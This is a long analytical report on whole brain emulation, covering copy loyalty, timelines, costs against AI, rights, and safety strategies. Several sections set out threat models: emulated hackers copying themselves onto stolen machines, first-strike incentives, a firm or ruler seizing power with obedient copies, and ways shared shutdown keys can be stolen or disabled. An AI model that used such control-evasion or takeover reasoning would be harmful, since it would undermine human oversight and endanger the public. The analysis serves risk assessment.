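Hanson gave no source for his claim that identical twins differ more when they live together than when they grow up apart. Bouchard, Lykken and colleagues (1990), in *Sources of Human Psychological Differences*, found that identical twins raised apart were about as alike in personality, interests and social attitudes as those raised together. A smaller British study by James Shields in 1962 found the separated twins somewhat more alike, but the later work does not support a large difference.

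In both of Bouchard's groups, the correlation between twins' personality scores was only about 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect match. People with the same genes, and even the same home, can therefore still differ a lot. Copies would start out much more alike than twins, because they also have the same memories, habits and friends. For the first days or weeks they would probably be more alike than any two people have ever been. After several decades in different jobs they might be no more alike than twins, and possibly less alike if each wanted to stand out. In his debate with Hughes, Hanson thought copies would diverge fast enough that society should mostly treat them as separate people.

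Copies that stayed alike would not necessarily be loyal to each other. Hanson thought some copy families might be very loyal and others might fight constantly. He also suggested holding all copies responsible for the crimes of any one, with fines that the family could insure against. Under that rule, even members who disliked each other would have a reason to prevent each other's crimes.

### Owner, family or self

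Ordinary self-interest is the best supported of the three possible loyalties. Slaves worked more carefully for a share of the income or a chance of freedom, and an emulation would start with the motives of a person who responded to such incentives. Self-interest here includes affection for friends and colleagues, which people have without special training. Self-interest could make emulations reliable workers as long as an employer or a state treated them well, but they might stop obeying if a rival offered better terms.

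An emulation's loyalty to other copies of the same person is plausible but uncertain. Twins are the nearest comparison, but Bouchard's team measured how similar twins are, not how loyal they are to each other. Twins also never have to decide whether to die for a thousand copies of themselves, as an emulation might. Loyalty would probably be strongest among recent copies and weaken as their lives diverged.

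Lasting devotion to an owner has the least support. It might hold in thoroughly tested copies that work for an hour at a familiar task, since they have little time to change and face few temptations. An emulated commander who serves for decades of subjective time, mostly among copies, is more likely to develop loyalties like those of the Mamluks.

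## Risk analysis of theft, war, seizure of power and means of control

An employer gains little from a loyal emulation if an enemy can steal a copy and run it elsewhere. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) asked what could make the technology catastrophic and found that much depends on computer security. They also thought the danger depended on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, and Anders Sandberg had co-written the 2008 roadmap.

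### Why an earlier start might be safer

Eckersley and Sandberg thought emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and its effects more gradual. Binder estimates that running an emulation would cost $40,000 an hour and that the world has enough AI chips for 2,000 of them. Suppose the cost of computing halves every two years. If the first emulation ran today, the cost would take about 15 years to fall to the $200 an hour that a senior professional costs, and governments could spend those years learning from a small number of emulations. If the first one ran in 20 years, it would cost about $40 an hour, and a supply of chips costing as much as today's would run two million copies.

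A later start would leave more time to prepare, but people may not use it. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), almost nobody has tried to work out what legal protections for digital people could look like, although the idea of emulation is decades old. A few expensive emulations might prompt more preparation than another 20 years of warning would.

Eckersley and Sandberg also suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more people's scans would then be ready when emulation became possible. A larger and more varied first population of emulations would make it harder for copies of one person to dominate. They were less sure of this and thought it depended more on the scenario.

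In *The Age of Em*, Hanson gives a reason to prefer a different order. If fast enough computers are the last requirement, he expects a broad transition that people see coming. If scanning comes last, people still see it coming, but fewer take part. If models of brain cells come last, the transition is narrow and unexpected. One laboratory might suddenly discover the missing rules and be able to run any scan already in storage. Hanson therefore recommends speeding up research on cell models. These models are probably the weakest step at present, so it looks fairly likely that they will come last. Expensive hardware would still slow the transition if the discovery came soon.

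### Stealing a mind

Eckersley and Sandberg considered emulation comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time, but more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is easy to steal. An emulated hacker could break into a computer and run a copy of itself there, and the copy could then break into another. If the hacker and every copy each captured one more suitable machine a day, there would be about a thousand hackers after ten days and about a million after twenty.

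Thieves might also steal the emulation itself. Pirating a word processor loses its maker a sale, but a stolen emulation may face torture or slavery. Hanson adds that its secrets and the money invested in its training are at risk too. Suppose a thief copies a bank's emulated security chief. He can question the copy as often as he likes, restarting it when it refuses to answer and trying a different lie, and it will never remember the earlier attempts. The bank can change its passwords, but the thief still knows how the chief thinks and whom she trusts. The bank may not know about the theft, because the original notices nothing.

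In his 1994 article, Hanson expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security. Some might prefer physical bodies with skulls that destroy their contents if anyone breaks in, and many might refuse to travel as data without strong cryptography. A self-destructing skull protects only the copy inside it, so each backup stored elsewhere needs its own protection. An emulation that keeps more backups in case of accidents therefore gives thieves more targets.

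Encryption is harder to use on a running mind than on a stored one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015), Eckersley explained that engineers could build computers that keep data encrypted throughout, but that nobody does because they are less convenient. Cloud servers usually decrypt data to process it, and a running emulation needs constant processing. If this protection doubled the cost of running an emulation, an emulation earning a subsistence wage could not afford it.

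Early emulations would be hard to steal because of their size. At Binder's estimate of two petabytes, copying one over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about six months, and the thief would then need 20,000 chips to run it. Carboncopies argues that a hostile emulation would be detectable from its power consumption and suspicious hardware purchases. This is reasonable for an emulation that uses 14 megawatts, but if energy efficiency doubled every two years, in 20 years the same emulation would use about 14 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten homes. A thief who ran it on other people's computers would not need to buy hardware.

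The evidence on whether defenders can win is mixed. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that defenders have to secure everything while an attacker needs to succeed only once, but it judged that, as of September 2025, AI had helped defenders more than attackers. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, find credible experts on both sides and warn that many organisations rely on old software and have too few security staff. Such organisations would be natural targets for thieves seeking computing time once ordinary machines could run an emulation. Until then, thieves would have to break into large data centres, whose owners can afford better security.

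Eckersley and Sandberg's advice about openness depends on whether people can secure the computers that run emulations. If they can, publishing the science and the software makes emulation safer, but if computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness may make it more dangerous. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively thought security was achievable, so they favoured open research and free software.

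### Reasons to attack first

Eckersley warned in 2015 that competing groups of emulations might fear one another enough to attack first, and that the conflict might then escalate in ways nobody expected. Suppose two firms each own 1,000 computers full of emulations. A surprise attack has a probability p of capturing all the rival's computers, and if it fails the attacker loses its own. A firm that attacks therefore ends up with an average of 2,000p computers. If a firm waits, and its rival attacks with probability q, the firm that waited ends up with an average of

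1,000 × (1 − p × q)

If p is 0.4, attacking leaves a firm with 800 computers on average, so a firm that trusts its rival does better to wait and keep its 1,000. But if it thinks the rival is more than 50% likely to attack, waiting leaves it with fewer than 800 on average, so it does better to attack first. Two firms that both want peace could therefore end up at war. Better security might reduce p to 0.1, in which case attacking would leave a firm with 200 computers on average and waiting would leave it with at least 900, even if it were certain that its rival would attack.

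If emulations ran much faster than humans, outsiders would have little time to defuse a conflict. At 1,000 times human speed, emulations could fit a subjective week of attack planning into ten minutes, before a human mediator had arranged a call.

In 1994, Hanson saw "no clear military implications" of emulation, apart from the speed of the transition and the general risks of change. He treated emulated soldiers as another case of cheaper labour. In his view, we can infer little from emulation about whether attack costs more than defence, or about how fast an army can grow compared with the economy.

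Hanson's argument works well for tanks and missiles, since cheaper crews need not change their relative strengths, but less well when soldiers, engineers and commanders are all files on computers. An enemy who broke into those computers could erase an army, or copy its generals and question the copies repeatedly. Hanson discussed pirates in the same article but did not consider what an enemy state could do with their methods. Shulman argues that groups indifferent to deletion would accept heavy retaliation, which is another reason to expect emulation to affect war.

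In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects poverty to make emulations more warlike and age to make them less so. He thinks their big cities would fight fewer small wars but more large ones.

### How one firm or state could gain power

Eckersley thought an organisation of copies would be easier to manage than one of ordinary people. Today, a billionaire who leads badly will probably fail because the people in an organisation have their own aims. An emulation could staff an organisation with copies that share its goal, so a thousand times the resources might give it a thousand times the capacity. That is probably too optimistic, since even copies with the same values can get in each other's way. Eckersley also worried that sociopaths might gain power through emulation. A sociopath whose staff were all copies would have no decent subordinate to object.

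The first firm with a working emulation would not necessarily be powerful. If it controlled a tenth of the world's AI chips, it could run about 200 emulations on Binder's figures. If they ran around the clock at five times human speed, they would do the work of about 3,000 people on eight-hour shifts. Many large companies employ that many people. With chips a thousand times cheaper, the same budget would buy the work of three million people. The emulations could write software, trade shares, design chips and look for weaknesses in other people's computers, and the firm could spend the profits on more copies.

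To use this workforce to gain power over others, the firm would have to outmanoeuvre its own government, which could cut off its electricity or seize its data centres. Chip makers could refuse to supply it, and rivals might catch up, especially if the science was open. The emulated workers might also refuse or alert the authorities. But most of these checks work only if outsiders notice the attempt in time. *Superintelligence 27*, a summary of part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, raises the possibility that emulations would extend the leading group's advantage enough for it to develop advanced AI with little interference.

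A government with an emulated police force would face fewer checks at home. Rulers normally need the cooperation of many soldiers, police officers and officials, some of whom may refuse to shoot at a crowd or may leak an illegal order. To staff an emulated force, a ruler would need only one person whose copies will obey. If emulations also did most of the work in the economy, the ruler could do without the labour and taxes of an angry population. Other states might still resist, though a large lead in hardware would make this harder.

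One possible safeguard is to divide control of the hardware. For military drones, Eckersley discussed a shutdown code that works only if enough of its key holders agree. A similar code for emulated police could require keys from a court and several political parties. Eckersley warned that spies could steal the keys, and that a drone's operator might disable the mechanism by something as simple as shorting a fuse. A ruler in charge of the data centre could also disable it. The code would also allow other people to end the emulated officers' lives.

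### Protecting emulations from their owners

Control can mean protecting people from emulations or protecting emulations from their owners, and a measure that helps with one can make the other harder. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) points out that anyone with access to the system can change or erase an emulation, which may have no control over the hardware it needs to survive. It therefore proposes strict privacy, legal protection or ownership of the hardware as if it were the emulation's body, and perhaps encryption or tamper-resistant machines. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) compares an emulation's dependence to that of a small child on its parents, but the emulation has an adult mind and may never become independent.

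The first emulations to suffer might be faulty early versions. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged emulations that researchers would have a duty to look after. It might be wrong to switch them off, and he was unsure whether researchers could store them and try to make a better version. Running even one on present hardware would be so expensive that a laboratory would be under great pressure to switch it off. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted by Gizmodo, compared making software that can suffer to engineering infants with mental disabilities for research. Sandberg did not reject all such research, but he thought we should assume that emulated people have feelings and rights even if we have doubts. Animals would be emulated before people, and he proposed judging their treatment by analogy with that of real animals.

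Making emulations safe for people could involve mistreating the emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. Engineers let her think she has escaped, watch what she does, erase her memory, adjust her mind and test her again. They delete many of her copies and use fear and stress to remove unwanted thoughts. One stage lasts ten million subjective years but less than two calendar years, which would take enough hardware to run more than five million emulations at human speed. The company then sells her labour, with special editions for armies and dictatorships.

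Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in Emma's treatment, including deception, brainwashing, confinement and making her work without fair pay. They doubt her consent would excuse this treatment. She would have to consent before the process that shapes her mind begins, and engineers who mislead her about where she is can't obtain informed consent. The company might argue that a less scrupulous rival would treat emulations worse, but if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear. Bradley and Saad think even a 1% chance that Emma has interests like a human's would make her treatment hard to justify, because it involves so many lifetimes of experience.

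Emma is an extreme case, as they acknowledge. She starts as an average of many brains, so she needs millions of years of correction. An accurate emulation of one volunteer would start with a working mind and remember agreeing to be tested. But the loyalty tests that Shulman and Hanson describe would still involve deceiving it, and a copy that withdrew its consent could not really leave if the examiners restored its saved state.

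*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that have objected to being reloaded. These protections would make Shulman's method much less useful, because one refusal among thousands of tests might bar further use of the saved state. Employers would also have a motive to prevent objections. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, notes that companies may train digital minds not to claim feelings or rights. If they did, an emulation's silence would be weak evidence that it was content.

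### Legal persons and votes

Legal personhood would let an emulation own property, make contracts and take its owner to court. Recent legal writing is mostly about AI rather than emulations, and much of it is cautious. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that most legal systems could make an AI a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes the fictional personhood of a company, which the law grants for convenience, from the personhood of a being with fundamental rights. It cites a 2021 survey of American court decisions that found little support among judges for extending fictional personhood.

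Emulations have a stronger claim to personhood than most AI. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza argue in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* that two beings deserve the same moral consideration unless they differ in a relevant way. Anyone who denies rights to an accurate emulation of a lawyer would then have to explain why it matters that her brain is made of silicon. One could still doubt that she is conscious, but her character and abilities would be the same as the original lawyer's.

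Political rights are harder to grant because emulations can multiply. *Artificial Persons* (2026) observes that "one person, one vote" assumes we can count persons easily. In a country with ten million voters, someone with enough hardware could make eleven million copies the night before an election and win it. If all copies of the same person shared one vote, a billion copies would have no more say than a single human. Hanson considers weighting votes by speed, so a copy running twice as fast would have twice the vote. This would stop people from gaining votes by making many slow copies, but it would require intrusive monitoring and give most power to whoever could pay for the most computing.

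*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. This applies mainly to the rights to vote and to own unlimited property. The rights not to be tortured and not to be copied without consent give an emulation no power over anyone else. Governments could therefore grant these protections early and delay voting rights until they know how to count copies.

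### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Main assumption | Who could enforce it | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on copying | Inspectors can find the hardware | Governments, eventually acting together | Mainly people |
| Licences to make emulations | Regulators are honest and well informed | A national agency | Both |
| Legal personhood | An emulation can reach a court | Courts | Mainly emulations |
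| Rules on speed | Officials can check what data centres run | A regulator with access to the machines | People or emulations, depending on the rule |
| Shared ownership | Those who run the hardware obey the law | Courts and shareholders | Mainly people |
| International agreement | States can detect cheating | Member states | Depends on its terms |

Licences could keep obviously unfit people from creating emulations, but Chomanski expects interest groups to try to capture the licensing agency. Inspections might not make up for this. He cites studies that found no effect of child-protection investigations on children's wellbeing, and sees little solid evidence that the boards overseeing medical research protect its subjects. He suggests letting emulations choose among competing protection agencies, or among countries that want their taxes. However, an emulation on a subsistence wage could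 pay very little for protection, and an owner who controlled its computer could stop it from contacting an agency. Chomanski's proposal for animal emulations might work better here. Under it, outsiders could sue on behalf of a mistreated emulation and keep part of the damages, which would give them a reason to look for abuse.

A maximum speed for emulations would give human courts and governments more time to react, but it would hardly limit how much work they could do. If cost is proportional to speed, a firm that is barred from running one emulation at 1,000 times human speed can run 1,000 at human speed for the same money. The limit would mainly slow work that one mind has to do in sequence, such as planning a campaign. A minimum speed would protect emulations. Sandberg has raised the idea of a right to run in real time, without which an owner could cut an emulation off from its human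 friends by slowing it down.

Shared ownership, like a tax, could spread the income from emulated work more widely. But small shareholders seldom control a company's managers, so one person might still be in charge of the data centres even if everyone in the country owned shares in them. Sandberg's proposal that emulations own their hardware would divide control more effectively, but it would also make it harder for a government to switch off a dangerous emulation.

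An international agreement would address Hanson's objection that a ban in one country only moves the work to another. Eckersley offered landmine treaties as a model for controlling armed drones. He thought they had been about as effective as a good treaty could be, although many countries had not joined. They are a less encouraging model for emulations, because a country that gave up emulations might lose much of its future economic growth, not just a weapon. Governments would also probably see little need for an agreement until emulations had become cheap enough to hide.

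## Forecasts of whether emulations could arrive in time to compete with AI

In Hanson's scenarios of 1994 and 2016, emulations arrive before any other kind of human-level AI. So far, AI has instead advanced faster than emulation. By December 2026, AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, write most of the code at the leading AI companies, and have proved theorems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. Nobody has yet emulated even a worm. Unless AI development stops, emulated lawyers and programmers would enter a job market where AI was already at work, so the scenarios no longer explain why anyone would hire them.

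### Dates and what they are based on

The 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom is now most useful as a baseline. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings of living brains capture about 100 times as much data as they did in 2008. The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Schons calculates that it would have to fall another ten-thousandfold, to about one cent per neuron, for a human connectome to cost $1 billion.

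Estimates of the time and money needed to map a mouse connectome have fallen quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, reported that the work might take up to 17 years and require $7 billion to $21 billion for people to check the software's tracing of neurons. Schons now sees a way to do it in about five years for $100 million. Much of the difference comes from a Google program called PATHFINDER, which reduces the human checking about 80-fold. With PATHFINDER alone, checking would still cost roughly $90 million to $260 million, so the $100 million estimate also depends on a method that makes each neuron easier to trace by giving it its own colour.

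Schons expects progress toward complete emulations to come in stages. An accurate model of an animal with fewer than a million neurons could take three to eight years and cost about $100 million. If that succeeds, a convincing mouse emulation might follow in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. Schons calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could take 20 to 50 years longer, which could mean the end of the century. The estimates are informed guesses based on technological trends and conversations with more than 50 researchers.

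Even if emulation succeeds in the 2040s, it might not produce the kind of emulated worker Hanson describes. Researchers would probably have to combine data from many brains, so Schons expects the first emulations to be generic. A generic human emulation would be very useful to neuroscientists, but it would not have any particular lawyer's training or memories.

Sandberg's own median date for whole brain emulation is 2064, according to *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, a question-and-answer page. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do. An older survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports that 46% of participants at AGI conferences chose emulation. None of the respondents from among the 100 most cited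 AI researchers did, and their judgement looks better now.

People who work on preserving humans for possible revival are more hopeful, though they were answering a different question. McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 of them in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*. On average, respondents gave a 62% chance that emulation will ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. Fourteen expected emulation to arrive before other methods of revival, such as repairing cells with tiny machines.

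The survey is weak evidence about timing because "ever" includes the distant future, and respondents were told to assume that the preserved brains would survive until then. The respondents were also an unusual group. Fewer than half of the 46 people invited replied, and 73% of those who did at least leaned towards thinking that emulation would be genuine revival, whereas only 27% of philosophers in the survey described earlier thought a person would survive it. The most relevant result may be that 17 of the 21 practitioners who chose a standard answer agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and their strengths. If they are right, a scan of the wiring could capture most of what a person has learned.

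### What it would take to scan a human brain

Binder estimates that scanning one human brain would take about 16,000 microscope-years, or 16,000 microscopes working for a year. The calculation starts from an experiment in which researchers swelled brain tissue in a gel and imaged 0.001 cubic millimetres of it in 6.5 hours. At that rate, one microscope covers about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the whole scan would take

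1,200,000 / 1.3 ≈ 900,000 microscope-years

Faster microscopes already collect images at 56 times this rate, which would bring the total down to about 16,000, but their resolution is not yet high enough to trace every connection. The estimate depends on engineers combining their speed with the resolution of the gel method, which nobody has done.

At $175,000 to $250,000 each, 16,000 of the faster microscopes would cost $2.8 billion to $4 billion. The memo's lower figure of $1 billion to $2 billion covers only the parts for microscopes built in bulk. A laboratory willing to spend four years on the scan could buy 4,000 complete microscopes for about $1 billion at most. It would also need staff, chemicals and storage. The raw images would fill about a billion terabytes, and even compressed a hundredfold, they would cost $200 million a month to store at the cloud price quoted earlier.

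The cost also depends on how many kinds of molecule the scan has to record. Fluorescent antibodies can label four to six kinds at a time, and about 20 over several rounds. Four rounds of imaging might raise the cost from $4 billion to $16 billion. Schons says an accurate model of a neuron might need hundreds of labels, far more than the method can now provide.

Electron microscopes would be much more expensive. Binder estimates that they would require about 190,000 microscope-years and around $100 billion. The memo bases this estimate on a mouse scan that 20 machines supposedly completed in four years, but no such scan has taken place. Schons describes almost the same project, with 20 machines running for five years, as a projection by the Wellcome Trust. Schons also estimates about $100 billion for a first human connectome, multiplying the cost of a mouse connectome by 1,000 at today's equipment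 prices. That is more than the tens of billions Schons expects a whole human emulation to cost, so the emulation forecast must assume that scanning gets much cheaper by the 2040s.

### Why the learning rules may take longer

An emulation also needs the rules for how connections change as the brain learns, and funding speeds up work on these rules less reliably than work on scanning. Binder thinks the rules for a neuron's behaviour over milliseconds and seconds are fairly well understood. Over hours and days, learning depends on genes, newly made proteins, hormones and sleep. Researchers can't easily observe this process because the methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue.

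One solution is to grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, then stop them at a chosen moment and examine their molecules. Each experiment gives one example of how a type of neuron in a particular state responds to particular inputs. Binder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and that 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, more than the scan would cost. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed. Neurons in a dish may also learn differently from neurons in a brain.

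The other option is to simulate the molecules inside a synapse and derive the rules from physics and chemistry. With present methods, this costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement as an experiment. But each simulation shows the whole course of events, not just the end. Better algorithms could also make simulations cheaper, whereas a living neuron takes one to three months to mature regardless of funding.

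Most of this expense would probably occur only once. People's brains differ mainly in their wiring, so rules that worked for one person would probably need only small adjustments for another. The first emulation might take decades, and the next few might follow quickly, as Hanson expected if models of brain cells were the last part to be developed.

### How long emulation would take after AGI

Binder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, well before Schons's date for a human emulation. AGI might then speed up the remaining work on emulation. The memo discusses how long the physical work would still take if AI far more capable than any person did all the thinking.

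| Step | Time | What limits the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the learning rules | 3 to 12 months | Each batch of neurons has to mature, and researchers need two to four batches |
| Testing on a mouse | 2 to 4 months | Researchers have to scan a brain, run the model, compare its behaviour and correct mistakes |
| Scanning a human | 2 to 4 months | The tissue needs weeks of chemical treatment before imaging |

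These steps have to happen mostly in order, because the method destroys the brain and needs to work on a mouse before anyone tries it on a human. Together they take 7 to 20 months. Binder gives 6 months as the very optimistic case and thinks it could easily take more than 12. The memo's summary gives "several years", which its table of steps does not support, although there are good reasons to expect delays.

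Manufacturing could delay emulations. A laboratory would need 64,000 microscopes to finish the scan in three months, and nobody makes suitable ones on anything like that scale. Binder assumes that factories could build them while other teams work out the learning rules. Testing could also cause a delay. Checking whether an emulated person's character stayed stable for five subjective years would take a year at five times human speed. A developer might skip this test, but then nobody would know whether the emulation could be trusted with a long job.

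Assuming help from superintelligent AI is also optimistic. AI that was only as capable as good human scientists would solve the remaining problems more slowly, and emulation might come many years after AGI. If AI were already superintelligent, emulations would arrive at least several months too late to help people prepare for superintelligence.

### The price of an emulation compared with AI

Binder compares the cost of having a leading AI model and an emulation write a 2,000-word memo. The AI model would produce about 3,000 tokens, or word fragments. Companies charge $10 to $30 per million tokens, so the memo would cost 3 to 9 cents. An emulation would need several hours at $40,000 an hour, so it would cost about a million times as much.

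A ratio of a million is too high for most work, because AI systems often write far more than their final answer while they plan, test and correct themselves. Suppose an AI system uses ten million tokens, at a cost of $100 to $300, on a programming task that would take a person eight hours. An emulation would cost $320,000 at human speed, or $64,000 at five times human speed. That is roughly 200 to 3,200 times as much as the AI system, which is still more than enough for an employer to choose the AI system.

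The 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model at once, or about 200 copies of a much larger future model. Hanson expects emulations to win back jobs because they could share machines with other software, but the owner of those machines can choose whichever worker earns more per chip.

Cheaper chips would not make emulations more competitive with AI, since they would make AI cheaper too. Only improvements that helped brain models more than AI would do that, such as hardware that stores each synapse beside the circuit that uses it. Binder expects AI to stay ahead even then. Evolution had to build the brain from living cells, and a faithful copy would use much of its computing on things a programmer's job doesn't require, such as controlling the body, which a specialised AI could leave out. This argument is strong for ordinary desk work,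 but it does not cover jobs in which the customer wants a particular person.

### Copies of trusted people

Some supporters of emulation want to copy a few widely trusted people and have the copies work quickly during the most dangerous period of AI development. The copies might check AI systems, do safety research or advise governments. The number of chips limits how much this could achieve. Based on Binder's figures, 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run 20 emulations, which at top speed could do the work of about 300 people. The chips would cost about $19 million a day to rent, while 300 professionals working eight hours at $200 an hour would cost $480,000.

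Scanning would also kill the people copied, and small errors in the learning rules might leave their copies effectively drunk or insane. Binder doubts that even a perfect copy would be more trustworthy than AI, partly because engineers can see much more of what happens inside a language model and will have spent far more effort testing it.

That comparison is one of the memo's weaker points. Engineers could read every numerical value in an emulation just as they can in a language model, and in both cases the difficulty is knowing what the numbers mean. Methods for aligning and monitoring AI are still unreliable, while people have long experience of judging one another's character. That experience may not apply to copies with unusual power, but a better reason for doubt is that anyone who can afford 20 emulations can hire thousands of trustworthy living people and give them good AI tools.

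### An emulation made superintelligent

A more ambitious plan is to start with a faithful emulation and make it steadily more intelligent, in the hope that it keeps its human values. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes this as a solution to AI safety and suggests adding neurons as one way to increase the emulation's intelligence.

Eon Systems has a similar aim. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), the company's chief executive says an accurate upload should feel like the original person, share their values, memories and moral intuitions, be editable, and run fast enough to keep up with AI. Andregg argues that without such uploads, a few laboratories will build AI that nobody understands, and everyone else will have to hope it is safe. This worry is reasonable and explains why someone might want emulation even if AI is cheaper. Eon lists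 Hanson and Sandberg among its advisers.

Andregg supports the claim about speed by noting that transistors are a billion times faster than neurons. That comparison ignores memory and communication, which would limit an emulation on ordinary chips to a few times human speed. The fly emulation is also weak evidence for the larger plan, since Eon Systems warns that it does not prove structure alone is enough to reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

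Sharing one person's values would also not make an upload safe for everyone else. According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom doubts in *Superintelligence* that human nature is a good template, and notes that copying someone's values might take a more accurate emulation than copying their ability to work.

Enhancing emulations would make this harder. Binder points out that small chemical changes already alter people's personalities, and that making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. Suppose engineers add neurons to an emulated scientist, who then solves problems twice as fast but slowly stops caring about other people. The engineers could restore an earlier saved state, but only if they noticed the change and still controlled the emulation. Rival companies would go on improving ordinary AI, which is cheaper to run and easier to redesign, so the plan works only if nearly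 everyone agrees to hold back from developing it.

### An emulation as a record of human values

Even an emulation that did no work might be useful to researchers who want AI to respect human values, because they could study it as an example of those values. They would need only a few emulations, so the price would matter less, but a few people could not represent the whole range of human opinion.

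Binder thinks easier ways to learn about human values already exist. Language models have learned a great deal about them from human writing, and researchers can interview people without killing them. This is convincing for what people value now, but less so for what they would come to value if they had much longer to think. Someone might defend eating meat at 30 and reject it after decades of reading and argument, and an interview at 30 can't show that.

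An emulation could in principle do the extra thinking, but it would be least reliable at this kind of task. At five times human speed, ten years of reflection would take two years and cost about $700 million. The emulation's learning rules would have to be right for the whole period, or its conclusions might come from a software error. Nobody could check the result against the original person, who would have died in the scan.

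Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope of building brain-like AI that is easier to align. Such AI would not require copying any particular person, so it could arrive sooner than an emulation. However, it would be close to the kind of AI that Bostrom considers especially dangerous.

### Emulation during a halt in AI development

Binder considers a worldwide halt in AI development the best case for emulation. If governments stopped AI from advancing, emulations might arrive in time to help people make AI safe. Binder uses this case to estimate the value of spending $100 million on emulation before AGI.

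Suppose emulations take T months to build after the halt begins, the spending brings them forward by D months, and the halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month. The spending makes a difference only if the halt collapses during the D months saved. The probability of that is about

h × D × e^(−hT)

where e is about 2.718. A very stable halt makes the time saved unimportant, and a very unstable one collapses before any emulation is ready. The probability is highest when h = 1/T, where it equals D/(eT). Binder sets T at 12 months and D at 0.3, which gives at most 0.9%, and then uses 0.3% because the halt is unlikely to have the ideal length.

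The memo multiplies this by a 10% chance that emulations would be useful at all, a 10% chance that a halt would then be politically possible, and a cut of ten percentage points in the risk of an existential catastrophe if they arrived in time. By this estimate, spending $100 million would reduce the risk by about three in a million, which Binder considers too little to justify the money.

Binder accepts that all of these inputs are guesses, and the answer changes in proportion to each. If emulations had a 50% chance of being useful, the benefit would be five times as large. The value for T is a more basic problem. Emulations take only 12 months to build if very advanced AI helps, so the halt has to begin after such AI exists. Governments would have to let that AI work on brain research while stopping anyone from using it to improve AI.

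If a halt began before AGI instead, scientists would have to do most of the work themselves, perhaps over 20 years, and AI would not make their earlier results obsolete. Binder puts present spending on emulation in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so $100 million is several years' worth. If that money saved 12 months out of 240, the highest possible probability would be 12/(2.718 × 240), or about 1.8%, twice Binder's maximum. The spending would then look somewhat better, but the halt would need to last about two decades, which governments would probably find much harder to maintain.

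### Bostrom on which should come first

Before AI advanced so far, Bostrom asked whether it would be safer for emulation to come first. *Superintelligence 27* summarises his answer. Emulations might make the arrival of machine intelligence slower and easier to control, because they would have human minds and would not be much cleverer than people. But somebody would probably still build superintelligent AI later, which would bring a second transition.

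A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if AI comes first, m the risk from the arrival of emulations, and b the risk from AI when emulations already exist. Having emulations first is safer only if

m + (1 − m) × b < a

Suppose the risk from AI is 20% if it arrives first, and the risk from emulations is 5%. If emulations come first, the risk from AI afterward has to be below about 16%, at least a fifth lower, to make up for the risk from emulations. Bostrom gives some reasons to think it might be. Fast, numerous emulations would be closer to the new AI in ability than people are, so they might find it easier to control, and its arrival would change the world less suddenly. But a slow first transition could leave several competing powers, which he thinks would be bad. He concludes that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition,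 but that the total effect of two transitions is unclear.

Bostrom also worries that research on emulation might produce something else first. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he describes "neuromorphic AI", which borrows some of the brain's methods without accurately copying any brain. A team that had worked out how part of the cortex learns could build an AI system that learns the same way, long before it could emulate a person. The system might be very capable but have no human character, and its makers might not understand why it worked. Bostrom also thought that a crude emulation with a distorted, only partly human mind would probably come before an accurate one.

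*From HLAI to Superintelligence* quotes a forecast that AI would probably arrive before emulations even if emulation research went quickly, because partial emulations would lead to neuromorphic AI. The forecast seems to have been right that AI would come first but, so far, wrong about how. Today's leading AI systems use artificial neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, but their makers did not develop them from brain scans. Binder estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring AGI forward by only about a day, because neuroscience now contributes so little to AI.

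Still others think partial success is the main danger. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a finished human emulation would be very helpful, but that solving 5% to 95% of the problem would mostly speed up AI. A commenter on LessWrong largely agrees but makes an exception for mapping whole brains, which could help people understand where human motives come from. The exception is sensible because a wiring map without learning rules is far from a working design, while the learning rules might be useful to anyone building AI.

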